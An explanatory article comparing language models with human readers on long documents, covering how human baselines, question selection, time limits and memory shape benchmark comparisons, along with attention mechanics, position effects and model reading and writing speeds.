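# Language models and human readers on long texts: where models lead and where the lead shrinks

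## What is compared and how human scores are obtained

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Given a contract, a novel or a stack of research papers followed by a question, it writes an answer. Since about 2023, some models have been able to take in whole books at once, and researchers have begun comparing them with human readers on the same questions. Models now answer many questions about long texts faster than people do, and often more accurately. Their lead shrinks or reverses on some tasks, mainly those that require gathering every relevant fact from many places, planning a search well, or using specialist knowledge that the text leaves out.

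Accounts of this research tend to conflate three findings: that models do better than people, that they do worse than people, and that they fall short of a perfect score on a test no person took. Only the first two compare models with people, and both depend heavily on how the human scores were obtained.

### One question, taken apart

Suppose we want to know what monthly rent a shopkeeper owed in July 2026, and the file on her premises runs to 90 pages, or about 45,000 words. It contains a lease, an amendment, an abandoned draft, fire regulations and years of letters. Models process text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, so the file is roughly 60,000 tokens long. A model can read it in one go if its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, is at least that large.

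Page 12 sets the rent at 8,000 euros from January 2024, with a rise of 3% every January. The amendment on page 71 cancels the rise for 2025. A letter on page 88, signed by both sides, lowers the rent by 400 euros from March 2026 because the tenant gave up a storeroom. The rent therefore stays at 8,000 euros through 2025, rises to 8,240 in January 2026 and falls to 7,840 in March, which is the answer.

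The evidence here is scattered, meaning that the facts needed for one answer lie in separate parts of a document or in several documents. The question is also multi-hop, meaning that a reader must link two or more separately stated facts to answer it. Everything else in the file is a distractor, text that is irrelevant to the question or resembles the evidence without answering it. The fire regulations are clearly irrelevant, but the abandoned draft on page 64 could mislead a reader. It would have cancelled the 2026 rise as well, so a reader who mistakes it for a signed amendment gets 7,600. A reader who overlooks page 71 gets 8,087.20, and one who overlooks page 88 gets 8,240.

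Testers can separate these failures by changing which pages they give the reader. In oracle retrieval, the reader gets exactly the pages that contain the evidence, here 12, 71 and 88. If a reader fails with all 90 pages but succeeds with those three, the reader can evidently do the sum and went wrong in finding the pages or in ignoring the rest. Models also differ in how they approach the task. A reasoning model, which is trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, might list the rent year by year. An agent is a model that works in steps and can use tools between them, so it might search the file for "rent" and open only the pages it finds.

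### Accuracy, chance and completeness

Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. It is hard to interpret without the chance level, which is the expected score from pure guessing. If the four figures above are the options in a multiple-choice question and only one is correct, the chance level is 25%. A reader who can solve a share k of the questions and guesses at the rest among n options scores k + (1 − k)/n on average. With k at 0.6, the same reader would score 70% with four options and 80% with two.

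Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, measured how the number of answer options affects accuracy on questions about images. They first cut each question to two options and later restored the original sets of two to five for 192 of the questions. Restoring the options lowered human accuracy by 16 to 21 points and model accuracy by 18 to 26.

Completeness, meaning whether an answer contains everything it should, is a separate measure from correctness. For example, if three pages of the file determine the July rent and a reader lists only pages 12 and 88, the answer contains no false statement but misses a third of what it should include. A multiple-choice test cannot detect this kind of omission.

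Free-text answers need a grader, which is now often another model. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google test of 544 questions that most people find easy, used Gemini 3.1 Pro. The grader received the question, a reference answer or a list of criteria, and the tested model's reply without its reasoning, and it returned yes or no. A second model, from a different company, then reviewed the answers marked wrong and flagged about 3% of them as possibly right. This suggests that the grader rejected few correct answers, but the review did not check how many wrong answers it accepted. A human reviewer, rather than Gemini, graded the human answers.

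### Conditions behind a human score

A human baseline is the score of people given the same questions as the model, under stated conditions of time, tools and expertise, though researchers often leave these conditions out. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 papers that introduce tests of questions about images. Of these, 52 gave no human score, and another 28 gave one but not the number of people tested. Only one of the 101 papers mentioned a time limit.

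They then showed how much these unreported details can matter. Volunteers saw each image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and learned the question either before or after seeing it. Their accuracy on two-option questions ranged from 66.9% with the brief view and the question afterwards to 81.0% with unlimited time and the question beforehand. Of the 20 models tested on the same items, 13 beat people in the first condition and 6 in the second. Knowing the question in advance added 5.2 points for people with unlimited time but only 1.8 for those with the brief view. Although this test used images rather than long texts, both variables also apply to reading, since a tester can impose a time limit and can show the question before or after the text.

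The human score also depends on whose attempts count. If two experts would each independently solve a task 60% of the time, at least one of them would solve it 84% of the time, so a baseline built from best attempts is much harder to beat than one built from single attempts. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with researchers at designing experiments, pays every expert for 4 to 16 hours of preparatory reading and then takes the best of at least two expert attempts at each task. Its baseline approximates what a well-prepared group can achieve. AA-LCR, a set of questions over several long documents, counts each tester's first attempt, which approximates what to expect from one reader on an ordinary day.

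Expertise can matter more than either. Any careful adult can work out the July rent, but it takes a lawyer to judge whether the landlord could lawfully have refused the reduction, so one comparison of legal AI tools used a control group of lawyers. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of cognitive abilities, has three human groups: high-school students, doctoral students and engineers with a degree.

Studies also differ in which tools they allow people to use. In *AwarenessBench*, people could use pen and paper, a calculator and an electronic dictionary, but no search engine or chatbot. Kelly and colleagues also ruled out calculators, word counters and copy-and-paste, because their models worked without tools. For long documents, the most important tool is probably text search, which can find every mention of "rent" in a 90-page lease in seconds, while someone with a paper copy has to look through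 every page.

### What published guidance requires

Guidance on building human baselines has started to appear, but none of the main documents deals specifically with long texts. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) recommend giving a large sample of people the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions, answer format and access to outside tools. The sample should be demographically representative of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. The system's result should be reported as the percentage of the sample it outperforms. They prefer this to comparing the system with the single best person, partly because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

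*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what developers should disclose about tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. The standard was written after consulting 23 experts, and most of it applies to other tests. A report should describe the people tested and how the testers recruited them, give their performance statistics, explain how the testers drew out their performance, and list every difference between the human test and the AI test. A developer with no human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison. The report should also state how far human graders agreed or, if a model did the grading, whether anyone checked it against human graders.

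Kang and colleagues also recommend showing people the question first and then giving them as long as they need, since that comes closest to how models take the same test. They call the result a standardized reference and warn against treating it as the limit of human ability.

These recommendations do not all suit every purpose. A representative sample of adults is appropriate for claims about human ability in general, but a law firm deciding whether to give its contracts to a model needs a different comparison group. Testing models and people under "the same conditions" is also complicated, because a model has the whole text available at every step of its answer and a person does not. One dispute about very short texts depended almost entirely on that difference.

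### A ranking that depends on rereading

For *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023) wrote 40 yes-or-no questions, each about a text of one or two short sentences with common verbs, no negations and three or five named people. In one text, John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary. The question is whether Mary deceived Lucy, and the correct answer is yes. Seven models answered every question three times with a reply of any length and three times with a single word. The 400 human participants also answered each of their questions three times, but each person got only half of the questions and one of the two formats. They saw the text and question together on the screen.

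People got about 90% right. The seven models as a group did not differ reliably from coin-tossing, and the best of them, GPT-4, reached 83% across both formats. The authors also noted that 51 people made no mistakes, which GPT-4 could not match, but this compares the top eighth of a human sample with one model and is weak evidence by itself.

Their explanation was that the models lack a mechanism for deriving a sentence's meaning from its words and grammar. They pointed to mistakes that people would be unlikely to make. For example, when the prompt stated that John read to himself, Anthony and Franck, Gemini did not answer whether Franck had been read to, partly on the grounds that it lacked information about John's reading material.

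Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, suspected that the human score was largely due to the screen layout. In a preregistered study, they gave the same items to 120 new people. Half saw the text and question together, as before, while the other half read the text first and saw the question only after the text had disappeared. The table compares their results for one-word answers with the original human score.

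| Reader | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| o1 (a reasoning model) | 100% |
| People, original study, text in view | 90% |
| People, repeat, text in view | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 81% |
| Falcon-180B-Chat | 76% |
| People, repeat, text gone | 73.0% |

People outscore every model from the original study when they can see the text, but score below two of those models when they can't. The models are unchanged between the two rankings.

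In *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better Than Humans*, the published version of the repeat, Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue for hiding the text. They say that people normally take in language once and in order, and go back over a sentence mainly when they have failed to understand it. They regard scanning back and forth between text and question as a kind of problem-solving. Rakshit, Hu and colleagues concede that a model can look back at everything, so they report both conditions. They also object to the items themselves. Four in ten ask about acts that people usually return, such as kissing, hugging or greeting. If Mary kissed Alice, was Mary kissed? The answer key has "no", but a reader who draws the everyday inference answers "yes". People and the two weakest models made more errors on these items, which looks more like a shared habit than a defect peculiar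 to machines.

The grading was also disputed. Rakshit and colleagues had 350 people re-judge the models' 840 free-length replies and overturned a mark only where at least 80% of the judges disagreed with it. They changed 191 marks from "wrong" to "right" and 54 from "right" to "wrong", which raised the models' score by a net 16 percentage points. On about another 38% of the replies, the judges reached no such majority either way, so free text is evidently hard to mark even when it is two sentences long.

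Participants in the repeat study scored about five points below the original ones, even with the text in view. Rakshit and colleagues attribute this to the original study counting two trivially easy attention checks, but Dentella and colleagues write that they left the checks out. Counting them would not close the gap anyway, since the repeat study reports that they made up 5% of the trials, and perfect marks on those would raise 85.2% only to 85.9%. The gap may have more to do with the original study asking every question three times and the repeat asking it once. In the published version of the repeat study, o1-mini and GPT-5 achieved perfect scores, but the 40 items had been public for some time and may have been in the newer models' training data.

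Two of the first study's researchers maintain their position in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (Moskvina, Montero and colleagues, 2026), which translated the items into 11 more languages. In English, people scored 94%, Grok-3 91%, GPT-4o 82% and DeepSeek-V3 75%. Across all 12 languages, people scored significantly higher in 34 of 36 comparisons. The gap was largest in Japanese, where people scored 98% and the models 51% to 59%. These are real deficits in the models tested, but the study left out o1 and GPT-5, so it cannot show that the best models of its time fell short.

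Murphy, Leivada and colleagues, in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT* (2025), tested a reasoning model, o3-mini-high, and reported that it accepted sentences such as "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have", which makes no sense on inspection. They scored the model against the rules of grammar and did not give people the same test. When Rakshit and colleagues showed ordinary speakers seven sentences of similar types, the speakers disagreed with the linguists on six. A model can therefore misjudge such sentences by the rules of grammar and still do as well as ordinary speakers.

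The first study measured how well people solve a small puzzle with the text in front of them, while the hidden-text condition measured what they remember after one reading. For long documents, the first is usually the fairer comparison. Someone looking for the July rent in a lease can turn back to page 71, and taking the lease away would largely test their memory. With the text available, people scored higher than the models of 2023 but lower than the reasoning models.

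### How the choice of questions tilts the result

Test builders want questions that current models get wrong, since a test that every model passes is useless for ranking them. Selecting questions this way has a side effect, which simple arithmetic shows.

Keeping only the questions that an existing model fails can create a human lead even when people and models are equally able. Suppose both score 80% on a set of 2,000 questions. Models get 90% of the 1,500 plain questions right and 50% of the 500 awkward ones, while people find all of them equally hard. The benchmark's builder runs an existing model and keeps the 400 questions it fails, of which 150 are plain and 250 are awkward. A new model of the same ability gets 135 of the plain questions and 125 of the awkward ones right, or 65% overall. People still score 80%, so they now lead by 15 points.

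A second filter often follows, to make sure that people can answer the remaining questions. Suppose four people try each question and the builder keeps those that at least three get right. If each person has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly, all four succeed on 41% of the questions and exactly three succeed on another 41%. The average human score on the questions kept, calculated from those same answers, is 87.5%. Part of this is luck, and a new group of people would average 80% on the same questions. The reported scores would still be 87.5% for people and 65% for the model.

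Kelly and colleagues used both filters. They included a question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries, and kept it only if three of four people solved it. Single-person accuracy was 80.3% before the human filter and 90.8% on the final selection. Only a test with new participants could show how much of that rise reflects easier questions and how much reflects luck. LongBench v2, a multiple-choice test on long documents, also dropped questions that were too easy for models.

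Choosing questions that models fail biases the comparison against models, so a human lead on those questions may come partly from the selection. *Humanity's First Exam* shows a model lead despite this bias. Its five best models, all released after the questions had been chosen, got 96% to 98% right on a single try.

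## How people and models keep a long text in memory

People scored about 12 points lower on the two-sentence puzzles when they could no longer see the text, and a 90-page file is far harder to remember. Models do not have this problem, but they do not always make good use of the text they store.

### What a reader keeps

Working memory, which holds information for a short time while a person works with it, is easy to overload. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (Emura and Sugawara, 2026) shows this with an experiment in which participants read sentences with single-digit sums placed between the words, solved the sums, and then answered a yes-or-no question about each sentence. With the sums, accuracy fell from 95% to 82% on plausible sentences and from 92% to 75% on implausible ones, such as one in which a cocktail blends a bartender.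 Overloaded readers seem to rely more on what usually happens and less on the grammar. Only 14 people remained after exclusions, but earlier experiments had found the same tendency.

People cannot hold a long text in memory word for word. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) describes readers as building a representation of meaning from words that soon fade from memory. Someone who has read a long lease file will probably remember that the landlord lowered the rent, and perhaps why, but could not recite a line of a letter on page 88. People read a passage faster the second time, but not as much faster as they would if they had stored it verbatim, which is some evidence that they lose the exact wording.

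Knowing the question in advance changes where readers spend their time. In *Human attention during goal-directed reading comprehension relies on task optimization*, a set of four eye-tracking experiments, Chinese university students read a question in English, then a passage of 117 to 456 words, and chose one of four answers. They got 78% right. The students looked longer at the words that other people had marked as most important for the answer, even after accounting for word length, frequency and place on the screen. Most of the extra time came from rereading, while word length and similar features mattered more on the first look.

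The effect was weaker in native English speakers, who may have found the passages too easy to need rereading. It mostly disappeared in the fourth experiment, in which 20 people read the passages before learning the question. They then had 30 seconds to reread but used only about two on average, so they answered almost entirely from memory.

### When the eyes go back

Even in ordinary reading, 10% to 15% of eye movements go backwards. In *Readers make targeted regressions to plausible errors in reanalysis*, Clark, Levy and Gibson (2026) gave people sentences that seemed fine until a late word made an earlier error likely. Readers tended to look back to where the error could plausibly be.

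One theory holds that readers slow down on a word simply because it is hard to predict. The usual measure of this difficulty is surprisal, −log₂ P, where P is the probability of the word given the words before it. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has 10 bits. Language models are convenient for calculating surprisal because they produce this probability for every word.

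Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the theory in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty* by tracking the eyes of 368 people as they read difficult sentences. Many were garden-path sentences, which readers tend to interpret at first in a way that later words rule out. In "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion", the hiker seems at first to have located a dog, until "was" shows that this reading is wrong. Adding "that" after "found" removes the ambiguity and gives a control sentence.

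The researchers took 409 sets of surprisal values from language models of several designs. They first used ordinary sentences to estimate how much reading time each extra bit of surprisal adds. If surprisal alone explained the delay on garden-path sentences, the same rate should predict it.

The prediction held up well when people kept reading forwards but failed when they went back. At the word that showed they had misread the sentence, people reading forwards spent 17 milliseconds longer than in the control sentence, and the closest model, GPT-2, predicted 12. Readers looked back from that word 92% more often than in the control sentence, while the models predicted an increase of at most 8%. Those who looked back from the next word took an extra 584 milliseconds to get past it, but the models predicted at most 29.

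A different way of converting surprisal into time would not help, because the same surprisal went with very different times. Among words with a surprisal of 12 to 15 bits, readers who looked back took an average of 802 milliseconds to move on in ordinary sentences and 1,840 in garden-path sentences. The models were small by current standards, with at most 12 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), but the larger ones predicted even smaller effects. Prediction therefore seems to explain how readers take in words as they arrive, while rereading looks more like repairing a failed analysis of the sentence.

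### How a model uses the stored text

Most current models use a design called the Transformer, in which every token can draw on all the tokens before it through an operation called attention. For the token that the model is processing, the calculation is:

aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √d)

o = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

The query q is a list of d numbers that the model computes from the current token. The key kᵢ is a list of the same length computed from token i, and the value vᵢ is a list of numbers representing what that token can contribute. To get q·kᵢ, the model multiplies the query and key number by number and adds the products, so a good match gives a high score. Dividing by √d stops scores from growing just because the lists are long. The exponential function exp makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum over all tokens j up to the current one makes the weights aᵢ add up to 1. The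 output o is the average of the values, weighted by aᵢ.

Suppose only three tokens are available while a model works out the July rent: one from the signed letter, one from the abandoned draft and one from the fire regulations. If their scores after division by √d are 4, 2 and 0, their weights are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. The output therefore comes mostly from the letter's token, with a little from the draft's. A real model does this calculation in many parallel units, called heads, in each of dozens of successive layers.

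The attention formula doesn't give a token less weight as it gets older, although many models add position information that can favor nearby text. But the weights must add up to 1, so irrelevant tokens can take weight from useful ones. An attention head with nothing useful to find must still put its weight somewhere, so some of it is wasted. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites a model that put 46.7% of its attention on the first token, which is usually a start marker without meaning. A modified design that lets a head output nothing cut the figure to 4.8%.

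Some newer models no longer keep every token available in every layer. In Kimi K3, which has a context window of a million tokens, 69 of the 93 layers fold each new token into a fixed-size state, where older content can decay. Only the other 24 can look up each token separately. Oh and Linzen expect this kind of compression to produce more human-like forgetting.

Human reading and model attention overlap to some extent. The goal-directed reading study also used attention weights from small BERT-type models to predict how long people looked at each word. The correlation was about 0.5, so the weights accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation. Untrained models reached about 0.3, so training explains only part of the match. After training on the question-answering task, the deeper layers gave more weight to words relevant to the question, much as people reread those words. The resemblance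 is in which words get attention, not in how they are read, since a model processes the whole passage at once and a person has to move their eyes.

### Predicting words better than people can

Until about 2021, language models that were better at predicting text were also better at predicting how long people take to read each word. Since about 2022, models that are better at predicting text have been worse at predicting reading times. Oh and Linzen argue that models have become superhuman at predicting text, so they easily predict many words that slow people down. The researchers attribute this difference to models' larger amount of training data, stronger long-term memory of that data and stronger short-term memory of the text being read.

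A typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3 trained on up to 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. Models trained on less text than usual match human reading times better. This fits the argument, but the evidence is indirect because cutting the training data changes a model in many ways at once.

Models' advantage in long-term memory is clearest for facts. Many readers could not complete "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", whereas a large model is likely to give "Tupelo" a high probability. Judging by reading times, models predicted proper names much better than people did, and the gap was wider for larger models. Models can also reproduce long passages from their training data word for word, including some that appeared there only a few times. The evidence from names is preliminary, because names make up a small part of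 the texts studied.

Larger models fit human reading worse, and Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025) concluded in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* that this is not explained by the models having seen the test texts during training. They checked this with models whose training data barely overlapped with the reading-time texts.

Repeated text gives the most direct evidence about short-term memory. When a passage appears twice in the input, models predict the second copy almost perfectly and people do not. Gruteke Klein, Meiri and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times*, found that models' surprisal on the second reading fell to nearly zero and no longer predicted how long people looked at the words. In several studies, researchers weakened models' access to earlier words, and in most of them this improved the match with human reading times.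 People are also more likely than models to accept "The keys on the table is rusty", apparently because "table" interferes with their memory of "keys".

The argument is weaker for garden-path sentences. Oh and Linzen suggest that models have little difficulty with these because a model may be able to keep several analyses of a sentence at once. But the eye-tracking study, which both co-wrote, included models with restricted memory and models that could keep only one analysis, and those models underpredicted rereading just as badly. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) offers a different account, in which reading times mostly follow simple statistics of short word sequences. If that is right, the poor fit of large models may have less to do with memory than Oh and Linzen think.

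Predicting the next word is a different skill from answering questions about a document. But the part of the argument about long-term memory also applies to answering questions, since a model may answer a question about a famous novel from what it learned in training, without using the copy it has been given.

### Does position still matter?

In 2023, Liu and colleagues reported that models used information best when it was at the beginning or end of a long input, and worst when it was in the middle. This effect became known as "lost in the middle". *Make Position Uninformative* (2026) reports results for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, on questions with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. Moving that document from first to fifteenth place cut accuracy from 62.8% to 51.3%.

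Explanations differ on whether the model's design or its training causes the pattern. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) shows mathematically that the pattern exists before any training. All later tokens can draw on the first ones, so the influence of the first tokens builds up from layer to layer, while the last token has a direct path to the output. Tokens in the middle have neither advantage. *Lost in the Middle* (Salvatore, Wang and Zhang, 2025) reports that training small models on memory tasks from psychology produced the pattern, and compares it to people's tendency to remember the first and last items of a list. Both accounts can be true if the design creates an initial bias that training then strengthens or weakens.

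Suitable training can weaken the effect of a document's position. *LongCrafter* (2026) trained two small models to link evidence across documents, and both almost always found the right document among 20, wherever it appeared. When one of these models was trained on a rival dataset instead, its accuracy fell to about 40% for documents that came late.

By 2025 the effect had almost disappeared from leading models on simple questions. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash retrieved all 26 test facts wherever they appeared, even when the input was near its maximum length. On questions with a single relevant paragraph, *MGAL* (2026) measured 80.4% for GPT-5 when the paragraph was near the beginning, 78.9% in the middle and 80.2% at the end. Claude Sonnet 4 did best in the middle, with 77.4%, and worst at the end, with 71.8%. These differences are small and follow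 no common pattern.

Some models still fail badly under harder conditions. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) placed school mathematics problems inside roughly 64,000 tokens of other text. A Qwen model solved 94% of the problems when they came at the end of the input and none when they came in the middle. Kimi dropped only from 98% to 92%, and DeepSeek, tested at 60,000 tokens, stayed at 98%. When the problem appeared in both places, the Qwen model solved 84%. In the middle placement, the task itself was surrounded by other text, so the model may have had trouble recognizing what it was supposed to do as well as finding the problem.

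Whether a language model is weaker in the middle of a long text can depend as much on the wording of the prompt as on the model. In *Mixing Matters*, Behera, Solanki and Anand (2026) moved one useful document through ten positions and changed nothing else. In a Transformer with about 3 billion parameters, accuracy was 5 points higher with the document at the start than in the middle, and 7.5 points higher with it at the end. A different prompt template almost removed the advantage of the start. A model with a fixed-size state had no such advantage, but stating the question both before and after the documents created one of 10 points.

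Models do worse with long inputs even when they have no particular trouble with the middle of the text. In *VELD-QA* (2026), which tested models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the best results with whole documents were 2.3 to 4.8 points below those with the evidence pages alone.

### Sentences that invite a wrong first reading

A reader can remember every word of a sentence and still misunderstand it. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) tested people and 31 models on seven kinds of difficult sentence. Four were garden-path types, and the other three used nested clauses, piled-up negatives or easily confused nouns. With reasoning effort set to low, GPT-5 averaged 93.7% on these three and 46.8% on the garden-path types. People scored lower on both, averaging 32.4% and 25.8%.

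The table shows accuracy in percent, with the garden-path types in the first four rows. The high-effort scores are the low-effort scores plus the gains that the study reports. The last column gives GPT-5's low-effort score on a version of the sentence without the difficulty.

| Example | People | GPT-5, low effort | GPT-5, high effort | GPT-5, plain version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | 13.3 | 32 | 87 | 27 |
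| The complex houses married soldiers. | 18.5 | 45 | 81 | 80 |
| The policeman saw the lights were off. | 29.7 | 45 | 92 | 53 |
| The chef hired last month worked overtime. | 41.7 | 65 | 94 | 98 |
| No head injury is too trivial to be ignored. | 28.0 | 83 | 82 | 94 |
| The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat. | 32.3 | 98 | 98 | 95 |
| The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain. | 36.9 | 100 | 99 | 100 |

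Some of GPT-5's errors on garden-path sentences don't come from the misleading structure. The question about the first sentence is whether the man hunted the deer, and the answer key has "no" because the sentence doesn't state what he hunted. But GPT-5 did even worse on "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", which has no misleading structure, and people scored only 19% on plain sentences of this type. Both apparently infer from everyday experience that he hunted the deer, much as people made everyday inferences about the kissing and hugging items in the puzzle-sentence test. The misleading structure causes more of the errors in the sentences about the soldiers and the chef, where GPT-5 scored 35 and 33 points higher on the plain versions.

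Amouyal and colleagues suggest that nested clauses and similar nouns mainly strain working memory, where models have the advantage, while a garden-path sentence makes the reader give up an interpretation they have already formed. They have not tested this directly. Higher reasoning effort raised GPT-5's scores on the four garden-path types by 29 to 55 points, perhaps because the intermediate steps let the model reconsider its first interpretation. In many smaller models, extra reasoning lowered those scores.

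The people in this study saw each word for 0.4 seconds and could not go back to it, and an answer that took more than five seconds counted as wrong. GPT-5 had the whole sentence available throughout. The eye-tracking data show that people most need to look back when reading these sentences, so their scores probably understate how well they would do with the text in front of them.

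## Reading speed and time to an answer

People who see each word for 0.4 seconds read at 150 words a minute, which is slower than most adults choose to read. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants. The average for silent reading in English was 238 words a minute for non-fiction and 260 for fiction, which has shorter words. Most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words a minute.

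Researchers had long given 300 words per minute as the normal rate. One often-cited basis for that number was a table of ten skilled readers, who Brysbaert concluded were probably MIT undergraduates. Even 238 may be a little high for the general population, because most of the participants were students. In one study of both groups, students averaged 248 and other people 218.

The average describes people who read for understanding or pleasure. Brysbaert left out studies in which people studied a text for facts, although that is closer to what someone does before answering questions about a contract. The reading researcher Carver had earlier theorized that people read at 200 words a minute when learning a text well enough to pass a multiple-choice test and at 138 when memorizing it. Brysbaert found no evidence for separate speeds of this kind, except between reading a text and scanning it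 for a word. Text length seems to matter little, since tests with long passages gave about the same average as tests with short ones. But the longest reading period in any of the studies was 80 minutes, so applying the average to a five-hour read is an extrapolation.

### Reading faster

The eyes partly limit reading speed. They stop about four times a second and take in seven or eight letters clearly at each stop. At seven letters per stop, that is 1,680 letters a minute, or about 280 words, since an average word takes up about six characters including the space after it.

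Rayner, Schotter and colleagues reviewed research on speed reading in *So Much to Read, So Little Time* (2016) and concluded that readers are unlikely to double or triple a speed of about 250 words a minute and still understand the text as well. Skimming is faster and gives readers a moderate understanding of the text. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Speed Reading Promises Are Too Good to Be True, Scientists Find*, the most effective speed readers are good skimmers who already know the topic and can pick out the key points. Carver put skimming at 450 words a minute and scanning for a particular word at 650.

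Skimming is often sensible for someone with one question about a long file. The shopkeeper's 45,000-word file would take over three hours to read in full, and most of it has nothing to do with the rent. But a skimmer may miss the letter on page 88.

### What fifteen minutes cover

*LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a time limit can change the meaning of a human score. The researchers gave each multiple-choice question and its document files to an expert reviewer. They encouraged reviewers to search within the files and allowed them to answer "I don't know" after 15 minutes.

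The median text has 54,000 words, which take about 3.8 hours to read at 238 words a minute. In 15 minutes, a reader at that speed reads 3,570 words, under 7% of the text. Scanning at 650 words a minute would cover 18%. Even the shortest text the researchers accepted, at 8,192 words, takes 34 minutes to read.

The reviewers' actual times were shorter still. They took a median of 7.0 minutes on questions about several financial reports, where the median text has 129,000 words and would take nine hours to read. Questions about single legal documents took longest, with a median of 13.1 minutes for texts of about 15,000 words, which would take over an hour to read. The human score on this test therefore measures how accurately educated people answer when they search and skim quickly. It is a useful benchmark for an office worker with 15 minutes to spend, but a poor measure of what the same people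 would understand after reading the whole text.

Other rules of the test also worked against people. If a reviewer answered correctly within three minutes, the question counted as too easy and went back to its writer for revision, which removed the quickest human successes. Reviewers earned a flat 25 yuan per question, so they earned nothing extra for spending longer on one. Question writers earned one bonus for longer texts and another for questions that at least two of three models got wrong and the reviewer could not solve in ten minutes.

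AA-LCR's document sets average about 100,000 tokens, or 75,000 words, which would take a person over five hours to read at the same speed.

### How a model spends its time

A model goes through two phases to produce an answer, and they run at very different speeds. In the first phase it takes in the input. Every token of the input is already known, so the computer can calculate the keys and values for thousands of tokens in parallel, one layer after another. The second phase is writing. The model can't start on the next token until it has chosen the current one, so it has to produce them one at a time, with a pass through all of its layers for each. The total time is roughly:

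T = N_in / r_in + N_out / r_out

N_in is the number of input tokens, and r_in is the intake rate in tokens per second. N_out is the number of tokens the model writes, including any intermediate steps, and r_out is its writing rate. For simplicity, the formula treats both rates as constant. In a standard Transformer, the intake rate drops as texts get longer, because doubling the input roughly quadruples the number of query–key pairs.

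Providers of leading models seldom publish how fast their models take in text, but a lower bound can be calculated from waiting times measured by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the firm averages the wait over four kinds of request: those of about 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, and a task with several steps. The firm's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that this OpenAI model from September 2026 begins its answer after an average of 3.07 seconds at its lowest reasoning effort. Even if the other three kinds of request took no time, the 100,000-token one would take four times the average, or 12.3 seconds. Assuming that OpenAI's servers had not kept the text from an earlier request, the model therefore takes in at least 8,100 tokens a second, or about 6,100 words, compared with four words a second for a person.

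The same model writes far more slowly than it reads, at 45 to 49 tokens a second averaged over the whole request. This is still about 2,000 words a minute, more than eight times as fast as people read.

Because the model reads much faster than it writes, the length of the output largely determines the wait. When it introduced AA-LCR, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 wrote 2.7 million tokens to answer the 100 questions, while Amazon's Nova Premier, which does not write out intermediate steps, wrote 22,000. If each total covers one pass through the test, o3 wrote 27,000 tokens per question and Nova Premier wrote 220. At GPT-6 Astra's speeds, reading the documents would take at most 12 seconds in both cases, while writing would take 10 minutes for the long output and 5 seconds for the short one. A model that reasons at such length spends about 98% of its time writing, and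 most of what it writes is not the answer.

GPT-6 Astra's waiting times fit this. At maximum effort, its answer begins after 200 seconds instead of 3. The kinds of request are the same, so nearly all of the difference must come from the steps it writes before answering.

### Effort, accuracy and cost

The table shows how much GPT-6 Astra's score on the Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, improves with more effort. The current version of the index gives a quarter of the weight each to knowledge work, coding, science and general questions (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The index has not included AA-LCR since October 2026, and in many of the remaining tasks the model works as an agent. The minutes per task therefore don't measure how long the model takes to answer a question about a document.

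| Effort | Score | Minutes per task | Seconds until the answer begins | Tokens written for the whole index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 3.1 | 3 | 10.3 million |
| Medium | 52 | 6.6 | 6 | 18.2 million |
| High | 55 | 8.0 | 37 | 25.6 million |
| Extra high | 55 | 9.4 | 97 | 32.3 million |
| Maximum | 57 | 19.2 | 200 | 54.3 million |

The first few minutes of extra work add the most points. Going from low to medium effort adds 3.5 minutes and 9 points, while going from extra high to maximum adds almost 10 minutes and 2 points. The cost per task rises from $1.42 at low effort to $6.24 at maximum. These figures change from week to week. At another time, Artificial Analysis measured 22.2 minutes per task at maximum effort, with the model writing 39 tokens a second.

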